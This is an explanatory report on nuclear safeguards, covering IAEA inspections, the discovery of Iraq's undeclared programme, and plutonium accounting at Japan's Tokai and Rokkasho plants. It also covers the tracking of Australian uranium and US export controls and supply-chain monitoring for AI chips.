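# Satellite and supply-chain tracking of uranium, plutonium and AI chips

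## What is controlled and what verification has to show

Nuclear safeguards are the accounts, inspections and monitoring that an international inspectorate uses to check that uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has close ties to the United Nations, has sent out inspectors since 1962. Satellites and trade records now also make it possible to check from a distance. Controls on AI chips, the processors that run artificial intelligence, are much newer. The United States began restricting their export to China in October 2022, and researchers now ask whether states could verify a limit on AI development by tracking the chips and the buildings that house them. Uranium, plutonium and AI chips are suited to such controls because they are hard to make and a nuclear bomb or a large AI model cannot be built without them.

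### From ore to weapon material

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element that differ in mass. About 99.3% is uranium-238, and 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily and keeps a chain reaction going. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines uranium as low-enriched when less than 20% of it is uranium-235 and highly enriched when the share is 20% or more. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3–5%, while weapon designers prefer about 90%.

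Most of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90% uranium-235, a level suitable for weapons, is done by the time it reaches 20%. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 4% means removing about 825 of the other atoms, and reaching 20% means removing another 140. Going from there to 90% means removing only about 27 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, but the pattern holds.

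Plutonium barely exists in nature. Reactors make it when a uranium-238 nucleus in the fuel captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. Every reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel produces some, mixed into spent fuel so radioactive that workers must handle it behind heavy shielding. Extracting the plutonium requires reprocessing, in which a plant typically dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically.

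In the nuclear fuel cycle, a mill concentrates mined ore into a powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed, and centrifuges spin the gas to enrich it. A fabrication plant then makes the enriched uranium into reactor fuel, and the spent fuel goes into storage or on to reprocessing. A weapons programme can branch off by enriching further or by separating plutonium, and either route ends with making metal parts. Some reactors run on natural uranium, so a state can produce plutonium without enriching uranium.

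The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It also estimates how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into metal weapon parts, and uses that estimate to decide how often inspectors should visit.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to metal weapon parts |
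|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxide and other unirradiated compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months |

The significant quantity is a planning value that allows for losses in processing. Writers often take it for the minimum a bomb needs, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls incorrect in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Seven kilograms of missing plutonium could still be enough for a bomb, even though the significant quantity is eight.

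### Diversion and undeclared facilities

Verification has to establish whether anyone has diverted declared material and whether the state has a facility or stock it never declared. Evidence that settles one question may not help answer the other. To detect diversion, inspectors compare what a plant should hold with what they measure, and use seals and cameras to keep track of material between visits. This accounting cannot show whether undeclared facilities or stocks exist, because they are not in the records.

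A state could use both declared and undeclared sites to make a bomb. In one example the IAEA gives, the state diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it secretly at a declared plant, and turns the plutonium into metal at an undeclared site. Inspectors would only need to notice missing fuel to detect the first step, but they would have to find the undeclared site to detect the last.

Iraq forced the agency to confront the second question. Iraq had belonged since 1969 to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a former member of the agency's Iraq team, reports that they were shown two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, on little more than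 a quarter of the large site.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything usable for nuclear weapons and asked the IAEA to inspect. The first team arrived in May and soon located most of the material that was already under safeguards. Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated highly enriched fuel at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. They readily showed the inspectors where it was. The prewar accounts of safeguarded material had therefore been reasonably accurate.

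At Tarmiya, which Iraq had declared as a transformer factory, inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for such a plant. Just after they left the country, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up and removing disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for electromagnetic isotope separation, an enrichment method that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then dropped. A second team traced the equipment to a military camp, where guards refused them entry. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues drove after it and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the parts.

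On 7 July Iraq admitted to work on three enrichment methods. According to Thorne, its declaration also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some recovered as a by-product of phosphate fertiliser. Inspectors who counted fuel at Tuwaitha had no reason to visit a fertiliser plant. The unreported uranium amounted to almost forty significant quantities of 10 tonnes each.

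Iraq tried to hide its nuclear programme even under Security Council orders. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports by the Federation of American Scientists, lists what Iraq left out of its April 1991 declaration: plants for processing uranium, two sites for electromagnetic enrichment, two for centrifuges and two for developing and producing weapons. The inspectors found no sign that Iraq had built a bomb or made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. In later reports, the IAEA added that finding "no indication" of prohibited work did not prove there was none. The same limit applies to any search for undeclared sites. Inspectors can make a search more thorough, but they can't confirm that it is complete in the way they can check that an account of declared material balances.

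### What inspectors may see

The NPT requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), covering all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The state reports its stocks, later changes to them and the design of its facilities. Inspectors compare those reports with the plant's records, measure the material and take samples. On routine inspections they may visit only agreed "strategic points". They give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced. The agreement also provides for special inspections at other places, but the agency needs the state's consent, which North Korea refused in 1993.

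Even before Iraq, the IAEA had the authority and the duty to look for hidden material. The governments that drafted the model agreement around 1970 considered and rejected a proposal to confine inspections to material the state had reported. For twenty years, however, the agency worked facility by facility. It had no routine means of checking for material elsewhere and did not try to establish that there was none.

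The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 supplied some of those means. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* recounts that the discoveries in Iraq prompted it. A state that adopts the protocol also reports its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, the buildings on its nuclear sites, and its manufacture and export of certain nuclear equipment. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to places beyond the strategic points, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' for a building on a site they are already inspecting. There they can look around, examine records and swipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

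The IAEA still has no right to go anywhere at will. It must give its reasons for access in writing and may not check the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically". A state can also ask for managed access, which lets it shield commercial or weapons-related secrets during inspections.

The IAEA draws its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. It must first have found no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them had an Additional Protocol.

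The difference matters in current diplomacy. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reported in November that the planned agreement does not include the Additional Protocol and does not bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. Inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Fast access helps inspectors detect diversion but does little to help them find an undeclared site like Tarmiya.

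### Looking from outside

Governments gave the inspectors the photographs of the buried magnets. The photographs came from what arms-control treaties call national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, used to check a treaty without entering the other side's territory. In their 1972 arms-control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. The drawback for everyone else is that the satellite's owner decides what to share.

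Commercial satellite images now let outsiders check a government's claim about a site. The IAEA bought more than 2,800 of them in 2025 and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field that year, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Newspapers and research institutes buy from the same companies.

Most of the images are optical. The camera records reflected sunlight, so it doesn't work through cloud or in darkness. Thermal infrared sensors measure the heat that surfaces give off. They can detect warm water leaving a reactor or a running cooling system, day or night, but their images are coarse. Free images from the American Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 m, and a few commercial sensors reach several metres. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. They work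 at night and through cloud, but a solid roof blocks their view, as it does for optical and thermal sensors. By comparing radar images from different passes, an analyst can detect fresh digging or construction, although the images take training to read.

Resolution here means roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. Consider a large lorry, 16 m long and 2.5 m wide:

- **10 m**, as in the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites: the lorry fills less than half a pixel and disappears. Cleared land, a large new building or a cooling pond is visible.
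- **1 m**: the lorry covers about 40 pixels. An analyst can tell it from a car and make out fences, cooling towers and large pieces of equipment.
- **30 cm**, close to the sharpest that most commercial operators sell: the lorry covers more than 400 pixels. An analyst can often identify the type of vehicle, trace pipework and count the fans on a rooftop cooling unit.

Sharp images cover less ground and cost more, so analysts tend to watch wide areas with coarse images and order sharp ones once they have a specific site to examine.

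### AI chips and the computing they supply

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers use them to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers over many passes through data until its outputs improve, and then to run the finished model to answer users' requests. Training a large model uses thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months. Running it can take a handful of chips per copy, with copies spread over many places. The same chip can do both jobs, and some modern training consists largely of running the model and scoring its attempts.

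The usual measure of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform just under 10^15 FLOP a second at 16-bit precision, a common format in training. Analysts express mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100. The older A100 equals about 0.32 H100s and the newer B200 about 2.3. The unit doesn't include memory, which matters a good deal for running models, so Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one even though it has more and faster memory than the H100.

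The unit allows rough estimates of training time. Suppose a developer wants to spend 10^26 FLOP on training and runs its chips at 40% of their peak speed. Each H100 then delivers about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or nearly 2.9 million chip-days. With 30,000 chips it takes a little over three months. Doubling the number of chips would, in theory, halve the time. A count of chips therefore puts a ceiling on what their owner can train in a given period, but no one can tell from the count what the owner did with them.

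Making such chips takes a long chain of companies. Nvidia, AMD, Google and others design them but mostly do not manufacture them. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC owns the fabs that make most leading AI chips. A packaging plant then joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of it from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Manufacturers such as Foxconn and Supermicro build the packaged chips into servers, often eight to a machine, and the servers go into data centres with the power and cooling to run them. Few companies fabricate the chips, but thousands of firms buy, rent out and resell them.

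Few companies can make advanced chips because the work requires both enormous capital and accumulated skill. A leading fab costs more than $20 billion, and only the Dutch company ASML sells its most important machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and small errors at any of them ruin chips, so a newcomer with the right equipment can still spend years producing mostly scrap. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel manufacture at the leading edge. China's SMIC, which cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines, has made fairly advanced chips by exposing wafers repeatedly with older equipment, which reduces its output.

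Nuclear safeguards distinguish items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count, from bulk material, such as powder and liquid, which they must weigh and sample. Chips are items, and their makers can give each one a unique identity, so they are easier to account for than much nuclear material. But chips emit no radiation that could help inspectors detect them, and a lorry can carry many.

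### The US export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, along with equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also cover chips that foreign plants such as TSMC's make with American technology. The first version applied to chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower connections.

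A year later the department closed that gap. It now relies mainly on "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, against a threshold of 4,800. Less powerful chips can also need a licence if their performance is high for their area. The department also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, partly to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China.

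In January 2025 the Biden administration issued worldwide limits on chip exports, but the Trump administration withdrew them in May, just before companies had to comply. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its policy on H200 sales to China from presuming refusal to reviewing applications case by case. Throughout, the controls have applied mainly at the point of sale. A licence names a buyer and a use, but no body comparable to the IAEA later counts the chips, and smugglers have taken advantage of that.

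## Counting plutonium at the Tokai and Rokkasho plants

Reprocessing plants are among the hardest declared nuclear sites to account for. Once a plant has chopped up spent fuel and dissolved it in nitric acid, inspectors have no separate items to count until the plutonium goes into cans, and much of the material they have to measure is behind thick shielding. Japan has built two such plants under full IAEA safeguards. Tokai opened in 1977, could process about 90 tonnes of spent fuel a year and has since closed. Rokkasho, in the north of Japan's main island, has a design capacity of 800 tonnes a year. Britain and France built larger plants, but as nuclear-weapon states they did not have to open them fully to the IAEA.

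### The material balance

At regular intervals the operator measures its stock and closes the books with one equation:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg in spent fuel and sends out 690 kg as product and waste. It should have 110 kg left. If the operator measures 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements and send samples to their own laboratory, so they do not have to rely only on the operator's numbers.

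The amount of plutonium unaccounted for is almost never zero, even when nobody has taken anything. CNIC's *Data*, a set of plutonium accounts from a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, lists 1.0 kg unaccounted for in 2004, separate from 1.6 kg lost to radioactive decay. Such gaps arise partly because plutonium sticks to pipes and to the chopped metal cladding of the fuel, and settles into sludge, where it is hard to measure.

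The rest is measurement error. The operator calculates the plutonium in a tank by multiplying the volume of liquid by the plutonium concentration, and both measurements are slightly off. Random errors largely cancel. If a plant measures 200 batches a year, each with an independent error of 1%, the yearly total will typically be wrong by only 0.07%. But if a badly calibrated tank reads 1% high every time, this bias makes the yearly total 1% too high. In the mid-1990s, measurements of plutonium solutions still had biases of more than 1%, about ten times the target, according to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995).

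### How big a loss has to be

Inspectors therefore need to know how large a discrepancy measurement error alone could produce, which they express as the standard deviation of the balance. If nothing is missing, about 68% of results fall within one standard deviation of zero, and 5% fall more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero. Raising the alarm at that level gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

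If someone removes 1.645 standard deviations' worth of plutonium, the results centre on the alarm level, so half of them fall below it and the inspector misses the loss. To catch the loss 95% of the time, the centre must be another 1.645 standard deviations higher, which makes the total loss 3.29 standard deviations, or about 3.3. For the IAEA's slightly looser goal of 90% detection, the loss must be 2.93 standard deviations.

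If a plant the size of Rokkasho handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an overall measurement error of 1%, the standard deviation is 80 kg. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is then about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each.

Smaller losses are less likely to trigger the alarm. A loss of 160 kg would trigger it 64% of the time, and a loss of 80 kg 26% of the time. For a single significant quantity, one bomb's worth, the chance is about 6%, compared with 5% when nothing is missing, so a yearly balance at such a plant is close to useless for detecting a theft of that size.

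Halving the alarm level would give inspectors a 79% chance of detecting a loss of 132 kg, but about one balance in five would then give a false alarm. Each false alarm means extra work, and OTA warned that if inspectors stopped taking alarms seriously, detection could end up worse than before. Lyman (2005) argued in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* for accepting more false alarms anyway, much as travellers accepted stricter airport screening after the September 2001 attacks.

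### Shorter balances and better measurements

There are two obvious ways to shrink the figure: measure more accurately, or close the books more often so that less plutonium passes through in each period. For the same plant:

| Balance period | Measurement error | Standard deviation | Smallest loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 80 kg | 264 kg |
| One year | 0.2% | 16 kg | 53 kg |
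| One month | 1% | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One month | 0.2% | 1.3 kg | 4.4 kg |

The table counts only errors in measuring what flows through the plant, so the 4.4 kg in its last row does not solve the problem, even though it is well below a significant quantity. The operator also has to measure what is inside the plant at the start and end of each period, and shortening the period does not reduce that error. Thorp, a British plant of similar type, could hold up to 600 kg of plutonium in process. If an operator measured such a stock with an independent 1% error each time, the two measurements would contribute 8.5 kg to the standard deviation. Combined with the 6.7 kg from a month's flow, this gives a total standard deviation of 10.8 kg and raises the detectable loss from 22 kg to about 36 kg.

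Frequent stocktaking is also impractical if the operator has to stop the plant and flush it out. Near-real-time accounting avoids the shutdown by estimating the stock every few days or weeks while the plant runs. Instruments measure the liquid in the tanks, laboratories analyse samples, and computer models estimate the contents of equipment that no one can measure directly, such as evaporators.

Analysts look for a trend across a long series of plutonium balances, each covering a short period. Random errors partly cancel, so after 36 balances their combined scatter is only six times that of a single balance, while a steady loss has grown 36-fold. A theft too small to notice in any one period can therefore become visible in the running total.

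A steady bias also grows 36-fold, and looks just like a steady loss. Analysts try to correct for the bias by recording a baseline when they are sure no one is diverting anything. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

OTA cited a 1985 German study that put the smallest loss near-real-time accounting could detect at about 17 kg if sudden and 24 kg if gradual. Another estimate ranged from 15 to 30 kg. These amounts are far smaller than 264 kg, but they are still enough plutonium for between two and four bombs.

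Experience at Thorp was worse than these estimates. In 2001 its operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate, described near-real-time accounting there as fully operational. But a pipe feeding one of the plant's accountancy tanks later leaked for eight months before the accountants found the first sign of trouble. The plant's safety instruments, several of which were not working, had not detected the leak by then. About 190 kg of dissolved plutonium had escaped by the time the operator confirmed the leak in 2005, as Lyman recounts.

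### The missing 206 kg at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plutonium extracted at Tokai since the plant opened was 206 kg short (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003), or almost 26 significant quantities. Over the same period the plant had processed 1,003 tonnes of fuel and extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium.

The 206 kg was a shipper–receiver difference, not a result of the balance equation above. Power companies had used computer models to calculate how much plutonium their reactors had made, and the plant compared those figures with what it measured once the fuel had dissolved. An error in the models could produce a difference even if no plutonium was missing.

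By April the government had cut the figure to 59 kg. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that officials attributed the change to a "computational error". The science ministry's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (MEXT, 2003) shows that most of the correction was real plutonium that the accounts had missed. About 106 kg had gone into the liquid-waste tanks with washings from a filter, bypassing the tank where the plant measured its receipts. Another 29 kg had decayed before measurement, and the accounts made no allowance for decay before 1994. The last 12 kg was stuck to the chopped cladding, where the operator measured it with a neutron detector developed jointly with Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

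No one traced the remaining 59 kg to a particular place. MEXT said it was about 0.9% of all the plutonium processed, judged this reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation, and reported that the IAEA had confirmed the revised figures. The judgement is plausible, because a bias of that size was ordinary at the time. But a small, steady diversion over 25 years could have left the same discrepancy in the accounts. To rule one out, MEXT also relied on seals, cameras, inspections and checks on the plant's design.

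The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the agency "remains confident" that no one had diverted any nuclear material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The IAEA had inspected Tokai since 1977 but did not reach agreement on random sampling of the liquid waste until 1996. Lyman doubted that anyone could give such exact figures for the plutonium in waste and cladding, which is notoriously hard to measure. The ministry conceded that the correction had taken too long. The IAEA aims to detect a missing significant quantity of plutonium in spent fuel within three months.

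### Seventy kilograms of dust

Powder trapped in the equipment explained a discrepancy at the neighbouring Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai. The plant started up in 1988 and turned plutonium and uranium oxide powders into reactor fuel. Workers handled the powder in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Some of it stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks and corners. The industry calls this residue holdup.

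The operator noticed the problem early and, with Los Alamos, built a system of detectors to measure the holdup inside the glove boxes. Lyman gives the system's overall uncertainty as about 15%. By 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for, and 15% of that is about 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. So even if all of the missing material was in the glove boxes, the operator could not prove it with the detectors. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the boxes open and take the powder out, and the operator resisted.

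In May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public. It asked the US State Department to press for the plant's closure, according to The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium*. Japanese officials said the plutonium had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," a spokesman for the operator said, as quoted by WISE (1994), an anti-nuclear news service.

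According to a North Korean complaint that the IAEA circulated as *INFCIRC/452* (1994), the agency said it had known about the holdup all along. North Korea was in a dispute with the inspectors at the time and accused them of partiality towards Japan. The operator then shut the plant, replaced old glove boxes and recovered the powder, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996, it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for. The process took more than two years, but it produced much stronger evidence than the statistical explanation for Tokai's last 59 kg, because workers recovered most of the missing material and could measure it.

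### What the IAEA added at Rokkasho

*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the IAEA tried to fit safeguards equipment into the Tokai plant after it was finished, and that the equipment proved unusable or inadequate. For Rokkasho, the IAEA began planning in 1987, long before the plant was built. More than 50 specialists from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission spent four years working out how to safeguard a plant of that size.

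Ehinger and Johnson write that it was "always recognized" that the available measurements were too weak to detect the diversion of one significant quantity. The IAEA therefore added other ways of checking that the plant was running as its operator declared. By 2009 Rokkasho had more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras.

Inspectors use cameras and seals mainly at the two ends of the plant, where the material comes in countable items. Twelve cameras monitor the spent-fuel ponds from above, and inspectors use six more under water to confirm that transport casks leave empty. Neutron and gamma detectors register each assembly as it passes and can distinguish fuel from other hardware. In the store for finished powder, inspectors rely on two independent systems so that they don't have to remeasure every can if one system fails. Cameras overlook the storage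 pits, while radiation detectors cover the entrances and a metal seal secures the back door.

In the middle of the plant, inspectors track the liquid as it moves between tanks. They determine its depth and density from the pressure needed to bubble air through tubes that dip into each tank. The 12 most important tanks have high-precision instruments that measure volume to within 0.05%, and another 80 vessels have ordinary industrial ones. Software compares the readings with the pattern that each operation should produce and alerts inspectors if, for example, one tank empties by 500 litres and the next fills by only 450. Inspectors also verify the stock in process about every ten days, partly because the plant's sampling system cannot draw from enough tanks at once for a full monthly check.

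All of this depends on the plant having the pipes and tanks shown in its drawings and no others. Inspectors checked the design during construction, before radiation made most of the process area inaccessible. They helped calibrate nearly 100 vessels and used a laser scanner to record the pipe layout in three dimensions, so that they could look for changes later. The checks also exposed an unintentional mistake in the main input tank, where protective sleeves around the tubes were trapping air and distorting the pressure readings. The operator had to cut off the sleeves at considerable expense.

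Inspectors could not verify every relevant feature and had to set priorities, according to Ehinger and Johnson. In large plants, more than 1,000 pipes and other lines pass through the shielding, and IAEA experts conceded to OTA that they could never completely rule out a hidden one. Inspectors share many of Rokkasho's instruments with the Japanese authorities, and some of these with the operator as well. The IAEA has to make sure that nobody can alter the data, and this proved so expensive that Ehinger and Johnson recommend separate instruments wherever possible.

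### Miller's argument and the IAEA's answer

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued against relying on accounting in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute. As Lyman summarises it, Miller started from the IAEA's goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month. At Rokkasho, 8 kg is about 0.1% of a year's throughput, while measurement errors at reprocessing plants were around 1%. Miller calculated that, with yearly balances, a loss would have to exceed 246 kg before inspectors could be 95% sure of it. (The worked example gives 264 kg because it assumes slightly more plutonium.) He also argued that the IAEA should be judged by its detection goal, because otherwise safeguards would lose credibility and states would have less reason to keep accounts strict enough to deter theft by their own staff.

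The IAEA had already allowed for the problem. Through the mid-1980s, its accounting target for a reprocessing plant was 8 kg or 3.3% of yearly throughput, whichever was larger. For a plant handling 8,000 kg a year, that comes to 264 kg. The agency later phased out the target, and its revised 1991 criteria do not mention it. Some people saw this as a move to stricter standards, but Lyman suspected that it also hid how poor the accounting was.

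IAEA officials told OTA that large plants were nonetheless "safeguardable". They expected near-real-time accounting to reduce the errors, and they treated the balance as one of several safeguards. Someone who wanted to divert plutonium would have to get it past the plant's cameras and detectors and also keep the accounts looking normal. Early in the process, that would mean moving thousands of litres of intensely radioactive acid. In its general account of safeguards, the IAEA says they deter diversion through "the risk of early detection". A much lower than 95% chance of being caught might be enough to deter a would-be thief.

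The officials also said that inspectors had met their inspection goals despite these difficulties. But those goals are largely a list of tasks, such as checking records and taking samples, and inspectors can complete every task and still be unable to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium.

Miller was right about the arithmetic, and the people who designed Rokkasho's safeguards accepted it. The dispute is over how much the other layers of safeguards add. They probably add a lot, since a diverter would have to defeat several different systems at once, but nobody can put a number on it. Inspectors can calculate the chance that a material balance will expose a loss of a given size, whereas OTA found the usefulness of seals and cameras "difficult to quantify". Even if the IAEA has a 90% chance of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium at Rokkasho, it has no way to demonstrate this.

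No one has tried the system at full commercial scale, though inspectors tested and calibrated much of the equipment with real nuclear material during commissioning. In the mid-1990s OTA expected Rokkasho to be fully operating by about 2005, but the plant was still unfinished in September 2026 after repeated postponements, according to a Japan Times article that nuclear-news reposted as *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

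## Tracing the origin of uranium in Australia and Libya

A material balance shows how much uranium or plutonium a plant holds, but not where the material came from or who handled it on the way. Exporters want to know this because they sell uranium on condition that the buyer uses it peacefully. They mostly rely on accounts, which follow quantities of uranium from one company's books to the next. When uranium turns up where it shouldn't be, investigators also study the material itself, which carries chemical and physical traces of its history.

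### From an Australian mine to a foreign reactor

Australia has no nuclear power stations and exports all the uranium it mines. It exported 4,869 tonnes in 2024, compared with a ten-year average of about 5,550 tonnes, according to Geoscience Australia's *Australia's Energy Commodity Resources 2026* (2026). The government allows sales only to countries that have signed a bilateral agreement. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) describes the conditions in these agreements as additional to IAEA safeguards. Buyers' own laws can reinforce these conditions. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Restrictions on the use of Australian-obligated source material* bars any military use of the material.

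The uranium leaves the mine as yellowcake, in drums packed into sealed shipping containers. It then usually passes through several countries. A Japanese power company might have it converted in Canada, enriched in France and made into fuel in Japan. ASNO's annual report for 2023–24 lists the international transfers that companies completed in 2023. They sent 1,969 tonnes to Canada for conversion, 675 tonnes to Britain for enrichment, 163 tonnes to the United States for fuel fabrication and 166 tonnes to reactors in Ukraine.

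While yellowcake is in its drums, anyone can check its origin by reading the labels and inspecting the seals. In March 2024, a lorry driver abroad returned from a break and found a broken seal and an open container door. ASNO worked with the local regulator, which confirmed that nothing was missing.

The conversion plant purifies uranium concentrate from many suppliers and turns it into one stream of uranium hexafluoride, and the enrichment plant mixes it again. *Appendix C*, an explanation by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), says that nobody can separate the uranium by origin after that. Australia therefore attaches its conditions to a quantity of uranium, which it calls Australian-obligated nuclear material, rather than to particular atoms.

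Two rules determine which material carries the obligation. Under the **equivalence** principle, when Australian uranium is mixed with other uranium, the operator designates an equal quantity of the same kind of material as Australian-obligated. It may not substitute lower-quality material, such as depleted uranium for enriched. Under the **proportionality** principle, if a fifth of what goes into a process is Australian-obligated, so is a fifth of what comes out. The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares this to a bank, where depositors expect their money back, but not the same notes and coins.

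Suppose a converter receives 20 tonnes of uranium from Australia, 30 from Canada and 50 from Kazakhstan, and sends all 100 tonnes on for enrichment. The enrichment plant produces about 12.3 tonnes of enriched uranium containing 4% uranium-235 and 87.7 tonnes of depleted uranium containing 0.25%. Because Australia supplied a fifth of the uranium, a fifth of each output is Australian-obligated, which is about 2.5 tonnes of the enriched uranium and 17.5 tonnes of the depleted uranium.

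The 2.5 tonnes then go into a reactor as fuel. When the fuel comes out, roughly 1% of it is plutonium, so the Australian share includes about 25 kg of plutonium, or three significant quantities. DFAT's *Safeguards on Australian uranium exports* explains that the obligation also covers this plutonium, which did not exist when the uranium left Australia.

Because of these rules, the stock that ASNO tracks keeps growing, and most of it is waste from enrichment. At the end of 2023 it consisted of:

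| Australian-obligated material | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Depleted uranium | 150,546 |
| Natural uranium | 38,483 |
| Uranium in enrichment plants | 27,932 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 21,547 |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 232 |
| Separated plutonium | 1.1 |

ASNO's report prints the last figure as 11.1 tonnes, but its total of 238,741 tonnes adds up only if that figure is 1.1 tonnes. Even the smaller amount is about 137 significant quantities. The material is in the European Union, Japan and Britain.

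### Swapping the labels

If an obligation applies to a quantity of uranium, companies can transfer it from one batch to another without moving any material. A power company with a little Australian-obligated uranium in each of several fuel elements may assign the whole obligation to one of them to simplify its records. Officials call this an obligation exchange, and people in the trade call it a flag swap. The two batches must be in the same category and contain the same amount of uranium-235.

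In 1988 the German magazine Der Spiegel alleged that the European inspectorate Euratom and the German company Nukem had used such swaps to get round Australia's rules. One of those rules requires Australian consent before anyone enriches the uranium above 20%. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges*, the minister John Kerin replied for the government that the uranium enriched above 20% had come under American conditions after a swap, while an equivalent quantity stayed under Australian ones. He said the swap had taken place entirely within Euratom's territory, where the agreement allowed it, and that no one had substantiated a further claim that some of the swapped material didn't exist.

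Friends of the Earth Sydney argued that Australian atoms could and did end up in French and British weapons programmes. The authorities rejected this, and the parliamentary report said much more evidence would be needed before equivalence could be called a loophole. The two sides were partly talking about different things, because the accounts are meant to ensure that a quantity equal to Australia's exports stays in peaceful use, which they can do wherever the Australian atoms go.

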